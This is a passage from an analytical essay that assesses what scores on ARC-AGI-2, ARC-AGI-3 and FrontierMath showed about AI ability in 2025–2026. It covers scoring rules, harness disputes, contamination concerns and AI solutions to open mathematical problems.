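The successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 and kept the grids but required longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape stands for an instruction. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. The older test needed replacing even without o3, because a large combination of contest entries could already reach 81% on its private set.

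The makers also tested people more carefully. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle and that at least two solved it. This shows that every puzzle is solvable without training, but not that a typical person would score 100%. If exactly two people out of ten had solved each puzzle, the average score would have been 20%. Like MMLU's expert baseline, the 100% figure describes a group, and perhaps no individual in it scored that high.

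The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the best, NVARC, scored 24%. Companies' models, tested on a separate unpublished set, were already ahead because contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. A harness built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that Poetiq's method has the model write code for each puzzle, then runs the code and fixes its errors. When an observer objected that this might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was general.

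Scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* and the contest reports show:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | – | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
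| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | – | 91.25% |

Ten entries in ARC Prize's table share the score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test is saturated.

ARC Prize had scheduled the 2026 contest results for 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. A score of 85% was the threshold for the grand prize in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, tied a $150,000 bonus to that score instead and awarded the grand prize for the best written account of a solution. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the grand prize. Faisal adds that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline, so other researchers can examine how they work, which they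 can't do with GPT-6.2.

### Training on look-alike puzzles

In *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026), the foundation that runs the prize credits both tests with having signalled the arrival of reasoning models. For five years, scores on ARC-AGI-1 had hardly moved as developers improved language models by adding data and computation. They rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length, and models without such reasoning still did badly in March 2026. This is good evidence that something other than leaked answers caused the rise, because the public puzzles had been online since 2019 and older models could have trained on them too.

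The foundation also believes that later models have, deliberately or not, trained on large numbers of puzzles like the hidden ones. A developer could do this without seeing a single private puzzle:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it try to solve them, and check its answers automatically.
3. Train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, perhaps for millions of puzzles.

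If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, a model trained this way will have practised on puzzles similar to many of them. It can then solve those with little of the on-the-spot adaptation that ARC was supposed to require.

The foundation's evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, while people see colours, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would match both digits one time in 90, so the model had almost certainly learnt the colour code from ARC material in its training data.

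But Gemini could have learnt the code from ordinary web pages about the public puzzles. The quotation shows that Gemini knew the format, but not that Google trained it on millions of synthetic puzzles or how many points such training added. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged in January 2026 that they could not measure the effect. The contest provides clearer evidence that people use the method, because NVARC openly relied on synthetic puzzles. NVARC also trained its model further on the examples in each test puzzle before answering, and still scored only 24%. Synthetic puzzles were evidently not enough for a high score, at least with NVARC's small model.

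The complaint rests on conditions Chollet set in 2019, before any model did well on ARC. He wrote that nobody should be able to reach a high score through unlimited training data, and that a good benchmark should avoid tasks "for which new data can be generated at will". He thought ARC's puzzles were hard to generate artificially. If developers can now produce them by the million, ARC fails the second condition. Under his formula, the extra practice also makes the same score count for less, because experience is in the denominator.

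The foundation's two readings of the scores are mostly compatible, because one concerns the jump between two kinds of model in late 2024 and the other concerns how high scores climbed afterwards. The foundation argues that practice on similar puzzles helps because reasoning models can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those they trained on, so even an inflated score reflects some real ability. This account is weaker for o3, which had trained on public puzzles, because there was no version without that training to compare it with. The foundation also goes too far when it credits the tests with "quantifying" the advances up to late 2025. The scores could show that models had started to reason, but not how much their reasoning had improved, because nobody knew how many points came from practice.

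*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models that have solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can also handle closely related uses of the rule they inferred. A model that had truly acquired the skill should manage these as well as the original puzzle.

The broad claim of 2019 has held up less well than the narrower claim about reasoning models. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's new set of interactive games. The low score doesn't strictly contradict Chollet's prediction that a solver would learn from demonstrations, because the games provide none. But he had also expected the solver's range to be close to that of human thought, and GPT-5.6's plainly wasn't. The result fits the concern in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

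By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* described the two grid tests as having measured "passive fluid intelligence", a narrower term than the "general fluid intelligence" Chollet had written of in 2019. He had already given the reason for the narrower wording in the original paper, where he listed the lack of interaction among ARC's weaknesses.

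## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 99.9% in six months

The ARC Prize Foundation released its third test, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026. Unlike the first two, it is interactive, and consists of 135 small video games with no instructions. No company's model reached 1% at launch. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

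### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The picture changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One game, code-named tu93, is a sort of maze with guards and moving patrols.

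The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, says that the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. By their test, two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The foundation believed that models had trained on puzzles similar to its earlier ones, so it published only 25 of the games, as a demonstration, and made the other 110 harder and deliberately different. It uses 55 of those to test companies' models and reserves the other 55 for its contest.

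Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that early models would assume they were playing a familiar game, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and stick with that assumption. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a different problem in GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% a little later. The model identified the mirror effect that one game depends on, but then moved between comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong without acting on it.

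### What the designers expected a score to show

*ARC-AGI-3* says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", so the series needs new versions as AI improves. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system beats the test if, when it sees the private games for the first time, it is at least as efficient as people on average across all of them.

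In their plainest statements, the designers treated success on ARC-AGI-3 as necessary for AGI. Kamradt told Push to Talk that "because humans can do these problems and AI cannot, we don't have AGI", and called this a falsifiable claim. In April, the ARC Prize foundation published its human results in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* had reported a similar claim about a preview of the test in 2025. If AGI means being able to learn anything people can learn, a system that can't learn these games isn't AGI. The argument holds as long as a low score reflects an inability to learn.

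Neither the launch announcement nor the paper says that a high score would show AGI, but readers could infer this from other things the foundation had published. At the preview stage, ARC Prize wrote that we could declare that AGI had arrived when an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues equated action efficiency, which the test measures, with learning efficiency. Together, these statements imply that a system that matched people on the test would be AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired to make the games, rejected that conclusion in Push to Talk. He said that saturation "doesn't mean we have AGI", but that while the test remained unsolved we could be very confident that we didn't have it.

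The foundation also said in its paper that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. Knoop went further in a launch-day interview, if TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) summarises him correctly. He expected the test to show when agents could work effectively in open-ended domains they hadn't seen before.

### How the scoring works

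The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level that the model completes, it is roughly:

(human actions / model actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%. The designers squared the ratio of human to model actions to punish trial and error, since a player who has to try everything has learnt inefficiently. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. Only moves in the game count, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

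Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across the games.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these figures are on different scales. The 0.26% measures squared efficiency, while the 100% means that at least two of about ten testers finished every level of each game.

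Human testers finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, in the results that ARC Prize published for the 25 public games. For one game, bp35, just 2 of 14 finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that an average tester would have scored 48% on the scale used for models. A score of 0.26% is also far below 48%, so the necessity claim didn't depend on the higher human figure. But a model that scored 48% would have matched the average tester while appearing to be less than halfway to human performance.

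### The April revision

At launch, the human baseline for each level came from the second-best of about ten first-time players. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player among those who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a model on a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize explained that under the old rules, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score, and a player who was well ahead on almost every level would lose points for a single slow one.

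Suppose the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player 14. A model that took 20 would go from 25% to 49%. Models at the bottom of the scale had much less to gain, and ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a point for people and AI alike. The published scores moved by less than that, and one of them fell:

| Model | Score at launch | Score in the April paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
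| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Both changes made the scoring more generous, so they can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell. New runs or a different reasoning setting might explain it, but the paper presents the April figures only as the scores at release. Either way, all four models were bad at the games, but the discrepancy shows that their order meant very little.

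The revision matters more for models that do well. Astra was later measured against an easier human standard than the one ARC Prize had announced in March. The higher cap also lets a model make up for a slow level by being fast on others, so a score of 100% doesn't necessarily mean that the model at least matched the median player on every level, although ARC Prize said it does.

### What counted as help

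The foundation said it would use no harness for its official leaderboard. Every model received the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win. The models had no tools, but each model's written reply carried over to its next turn. Strictly speaking, this is still a harness, because software has to control what information the model has available from one move to the next.

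The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, without counting any that people had built into a system designed for the games. Its human testers had no preparation, and according to The Decoder, Chollet argued that a true AGI shouldn't need special help with tasks that ordinary people can do without it.

The paper supports this with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the whole public set. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, which most of the human testers had also failed to finish, it scored 0% both times. Neither game was among the three that the Duke team had worked with, although The Decoder described tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unfamiliar one. The paper concludes that the performance of such harnesses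 doesn't carry over to unseen games, but this harness did carry over to one of the two, so the experiment is weaker support for the policy than the paper suggests.

Kamradt told Push to Talk that the foundation would accept whatever a company offered the public behind its API, the interface through which customers use its model, because it had to be general enough for many uses. The foundation wouldn't accept a prompt to which somebody had added advice about how to play.

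On 29 July 2026 OpenAI argued that the official set-up caused much of the poor showing of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the private games. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

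OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is good. The settings contain no advice about the games, and any customer can use them for other work, so they fall on the permitted side of Kamradt's line. Human testers could also remember between moves what they had been trying to do. Some of the difficulty was therefore irrelevant in Messick's sense, which weakens the necessity claim. With these settings, Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for an average tester, but the gap was much narrower than it was with the official score. The official scores of other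 models may have been too low for the same reason.

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to keep its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the Standard harness as the fairer way to compare companies, and adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

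### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 games that it uses for companies' models, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects scores with the Provider Adapter but affects them a great deal with the Standard harness, although Astra scored twice as high there with no reasoning as with a little. A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. The foundation didn't test this, but it would fit OpenAI's diagnosis. If the explanation is right, the Standard score depends partly on how well a model performs without its earlier private reasoning.

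OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the test. Its table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. In a Hacker News discussion, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened by kibae, a commenter called the comparison extremely misleading and quoted OpenAI's own estimate that Sol would get about 30% with the same harness. The complaint is fair, because Astra led Sol by about 55 points on the Standard harness and about 70 on OpenAI's, not the 92 that the table implies. Either lead is still an enormous improvement for one generation of models. The table omits Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, considered Astra's main competitor, because nobody had published a score for it.

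In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

ARC Prize had not expected this. It recalls that before the launch it "hypothesized that action efficiency would remain a dividing line between humans and AI", and thought that even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. It now says that brute-force methods still do, but that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize gives this account after the event, but it has little reason to invent a failed prediction, and its scoring rule makes most sense if it expected something like this. If the new description is right, measuring efficiency adds less than ARC Prize had hoped,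 because counting completed levels would rank leading models in much the same way.

The replays offer some evidence of how Astra learnt. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned to make. In a separate set-up that allowed it to write code, it started tu93 by writing a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, a model of the patrols and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. A model that was only recalling a solution would not have needed most of this.

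Counting actions leaves out how much a run costs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The count also leaves out practice before the test, although Chollet's 2019 formula divides by it. Kamradt had told Push to Talk that the foundation always asks companies whether they have trained on ARC, but the Astra post doesn't report OpenAI's answer. OpenAI says in a footnote that the harness changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether the training did. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so training on similar games should help less than training on similar puzzles did with the grid tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this Astra's training included.

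Under the paper's definition, beating the test requires human-level efficiency across all the private games. Astra's published result covers half of them, so it hasn't quite met that definition. With scores this close to the maximum, it would be surprising if the other half changed the overall result much.

### "The AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when GPT-6 Astra debuted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI didn't officially adopt his view, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

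TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* said the benchmark results supported some of Brockman's confidence, and compared Astra's 99.9% with an average human tester's 48%. The comparison mixes two sets of games. Astra's score comes from the private games, but OpenAI had published the 48% estimate beside Sol's scores on the public games, which are easier. An average person would probably score even lower on the private games. But a wide lead over people on these games shows AGI only if the games represent everything people can learn, and the gap in scores is no evidence that they do.

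ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" and said Astra had matched and surpassed people on its measure of action efficiency. It said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. OpenAI's launch page quotes Kamradt describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", without this caveat.

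The post says the foundation "made it clear" at the launch that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It gives no source for the quoted phrase, which appears in neither the announcement of 25 March nor the April version of the paper. The foundation may have said it at the launch event or elsewhere. Donkers had made the same point in the spring, when models were still below 1%, and the paper calls its target a moving one, so the foundation can hardly have regarded this test as final. It didn't invent the caveat after Astra's success. As with ARC-AGI-1, however, it had given its doubts about a high score much less prominence than its conclusions from the low ones.

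The foundation did change how it interpreted progress. The paper had presented the leaderboard as a guide to how close models were to human-level general intelligence. Scores then rose from under 1% to 99.9% in just over five months, but the foundation doesn't believe that AI covered nearly the whole distance to AGI in that time. Knoop had reportedly hoped that success would signal agents able to work in open-ended domains, but the post describes the games as closed-ended. Their rules and goals were just as fixed in March, so the foundation could have stated this limit at launch.

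Donkers had also told Push to Talk that, in his personal view, only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would saturate the test, probably for reasons that had nothing to do with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He didn't think a big laboratory could do it by spending money and computation. His prediction resembles Simon's about chess and Levesque's about pronouns. A big laboratory did solve Donkers' games, and OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which it was already using in the models that had failed.

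## FrontierMath: a test followed by the ability it pointed to

Leading models also went from almost nothing to nearly full marks on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Unlike grid puzzles and games, mathematics has famous unsolved problems, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve them. We therefore have evidence from outside the test about what its scores meant.

### How Epoch AI built the test

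Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. The benchmark consisted of hundreds of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Leading models were already scoring over 90% on older mathematics tests. The new problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve, and none had been published, so models couldn't have learnt the answers from the web.

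Each answer is a whole number or another exact object, such as a matrix, so that a computer can mark it. One sample problem calls for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Models can write and run Python code while they work. The makers wanted the problems to be "guessproof", with answers so large or complicated that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

Requiring large numerical answers stops blind guessing, but a solver can sometimes find the answer by spotting a pattern. Someone who adds up the first few odd numbers gets 1, 4, 9 and 16, recognises the squares, and can correctly say that the first million odd numbers add up to a trillion without proving anything. Reviewers looked for shortcuts like this but didn't catch them all. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes the paper's warning that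 a correct answer "does not mean that its reasoning was correct". On one problem, a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess. The researchers replied that guessing couldn't work on most of the problems because the models' scores were so low. That was a good argument in 2024, but it no longer held once scores rose.

The original problems became Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes them as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added in 2025, consists of research-level mathematics. Each contributor to it had to prepare a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research.

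### What a high score would show, and when

Besiroglu and colleagues called the test a significant step towards evaluating whether AI has "research-level mathematical reasoning capabilities". They also made the stronger claim that each problem tests "genuine mathematical understanding", which implies that anyone who solves it has some. Elsewhere Epoch AI wrote that solving the problems was "not quite the same as constructing original proofs", but would help to track AI's progress in mathematics. It similarly described Tier 4 as a yardstick of progress "towards autonomous research capability". Apart from the phrase about understanding, these are progress claims.

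Scientific American drew a stronger conclusion from the early scores, all under 2%, writing that they showed the models "lacked the ability to reason". But failing the test doesn't show an inability to reason, because Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, looked at some of the harder problems and said that he had no idea how to solve them.

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years", as AI World reports. He thought that in the near term, solving them would take either a real expert or someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps with help from AI and algebra software. In Epoch AI's interviews, Tao also doubted that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. Richard Borcherds, a third medallist, guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years. He remembered strong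 chess players insisting that computers would soon stop improving, and he gave little weight to mathematicians who said the same about mathematics.

### OpenAI's score and OpenAI's money

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where no other model had passed 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the people who wrote the problems hadn't known this, and that most of them believed Epoch AI would keep the answers to itself. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

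Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed most of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but Epoch AI could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that set can't have been used to check o3's score in December. The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the organisation should have pushed harder for openness and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

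FrontierMath's main protection against contamination was secrecy, and OpenAI, which had the record score, also had the answers. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but a company can gain an advantage without training on a test, for example by keeping whichever version of its model scores highest on it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. The 25% reported in December had come from a version that used more computation. Epoch AI suggested that the gap might also be due to a stronger harness or to a different selection of problems, since the older version of the test had 180 problems and the newer one 290. The lower score is therefore poor evidence of cheating, though it shows that the 25% did not apply to the model the public could use.

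Later results give a better idea of whether access mattered. On Tier 4, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of 48 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld set. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see. We would expect the opposite if access had helped, although eight problems is a small sample. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had no access to the commissioned problems, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points. OpenAI's access was still a reason to criticise how Epoch AI had treated its contributors, but it could no longer explain the high scores.

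### From 2% to 98%, with a new answer key

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | 2% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, OpenAI's own test | 25% | – |
| April 2025 | o3 as released | 10% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% |
| June 2026, corrected test | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected test | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

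The Fable 5 scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI gives Astra's score more exactly as 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems.

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. At launch, a second review of a sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Late in 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously estimated the error rate at 10%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350.

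If a third of the problems had unusable answers, a perfect solver would have scored only about 67% on the old version. By late 2025, models had collectively solved 57%, so they were much closer to the ceiling than it seemed. Epoch AI had estimated that another 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for those models, but some of those problems were probably flawed rather than too hard.

Corrections can't explain the whole rise in 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems in January, and the corrected version changed or removed 38% of that tier. Even if none of those problems could have been answered correctly, the model would have solved about half of the rest, well short of Fable 5's 88%.

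### Problems that nobody had solved

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture was that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface grows barely faster than *n*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts the result among AI's autonomous contributions to research. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called it and two other AI solutions a watershed because the problems were famous and had been the subject of many earlier papers.

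On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture holds that if a transformation of space given by polynomials changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial transformation can undo it.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that sets a very tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent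 checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The unit distance result is therefore the clearest evidence of what AI can do alone, though the Riemann proof is the most impressive evidence of what it can contribute. Tao's doubts about unassisted AI research had lasted about 18 months.

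### Epoch AI's tests on unsolved problems

Epoch AI had begun to prepare for this in January 2026 with FrontierMath: Open Problems, which started with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In its *FrontierMath* announcement, Epoch AI claimed that any solution would be "a meaningful advance in the frontier of human knowledge". A program can check a proposed answer to each problem, even though nobody knows a correct one. For example, a program can easily test whether a polynomial has a certain symmetry, but it is extremely hard to find one that does.

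The announcement also listed in advance what would make a solution less impressive, so that nobody could later accuse Epoch AI of changing its standards. A human might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might have contained most of the solution, or a company might have used a month of supercomputer time on a search. AI might also be unusually good at problems whose solutions a program can check.

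The first solution that Epoch AI announced, in March, was to a problem about hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had rated it "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* says the result matched his assessment. On 31 July Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. In March it had removed another problem on similar grounds, and AI had produced a solution to that one too. The list of caveats didn't include misjudging a problem's importance, so both removals look like the AI effect. But Epoch AI recorded them publicly, and in September it also changed a rule in AI's favour. It introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions that people would probably not have reached without AI, and suggested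 counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories.

The second test, FrontierMath Erdős, is better for comparing models. AI companies rarely announce their failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 problems, which Bloom had chosen as the most interesting and difficult of 652 unsolved ones. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

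| Model | Tier 4, corrected test | Erdős problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0 |

The repeat runs suggest that Astra's lead of two solutions to none was not chance. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed at both. With larger budgets, it solved three more problems but never the other 63. One of the three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. These extra runs raised the total cost to more than $220,000.

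The requirement to use Lean makes all the models look weaker than they are. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Even so, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) seems right to call AI breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". A model can get 88% on Tier 4 and still fail at all of these problems, so the score did not show how often a model would succeed in research.

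### How well the launch claim held up

The order of events mostly supports the makers. Tier 4 scores were rising in January 2026, when Epoch AI wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. AI had already solved a few minor Erdős problems. The unit distance result came in May, Fable 5's 88% in June, and the Riemann proof in November. So the scores gave some warning, although the first major result came before any model had reached 80%.

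The fact that AI's research ability came after its FrontierMath scores doesn't prove much on its own, because models were improving at almost everything. ARC-AGI-2 scores also climbed steeply in the first half of 2026, and hardly anyone would have used its coloured-grid puzzles to forecast proofs. A better reason to credit FrontierMath is that its problems resemble the research that AI went on to do. Tier 4 tests command of specialists' techniques, and Bloom, in commentary that Epoch AI published, writes that AI's progress so far has come from existing techniques, often combined in unexpected ways. The unit distance solution, for example, applied class field theory, a deep part of number theory, to a question about points on a plane. Epoch AI also had a smaller inference to make, from hard mathematics to harder mathematics, than Newell, Shaw and Simon, who reasoned from chess to thought in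 general.

The progress claim therefore proved correct, though Epoch AI had no evidence at launch that its scores would carry over to research. This was partly luck, since faulty answers in up to 42% of the problems could have ruined the test, but they mainly lowered scores and didn't hide the improvement. If anything, people involved with the benchmark expected too little. Dan Romik, a mathematician on the editorial board of Open Problems, forecast that for at least a year any AI breakthrough would have a fairly short proof and would probably be a counterexample or a rare object, but the Riemann proof is neither short nor a counterexample.

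FrontierMath can no longer separate the best models, but its high scores did reflect real ability, which was only partly true of BERT's scores on MNLI. The claim about "genuine mathematical understanding" is harder to settle. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers's standard for something close to it is a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never considered trying. The Riemann proof might qualify, but nobody can yet tell by reading it. Alpöge called his own attempt at a readable version, which passed 250,000 pages, an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

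## SWE-bench: from solving real software issues to a retired test

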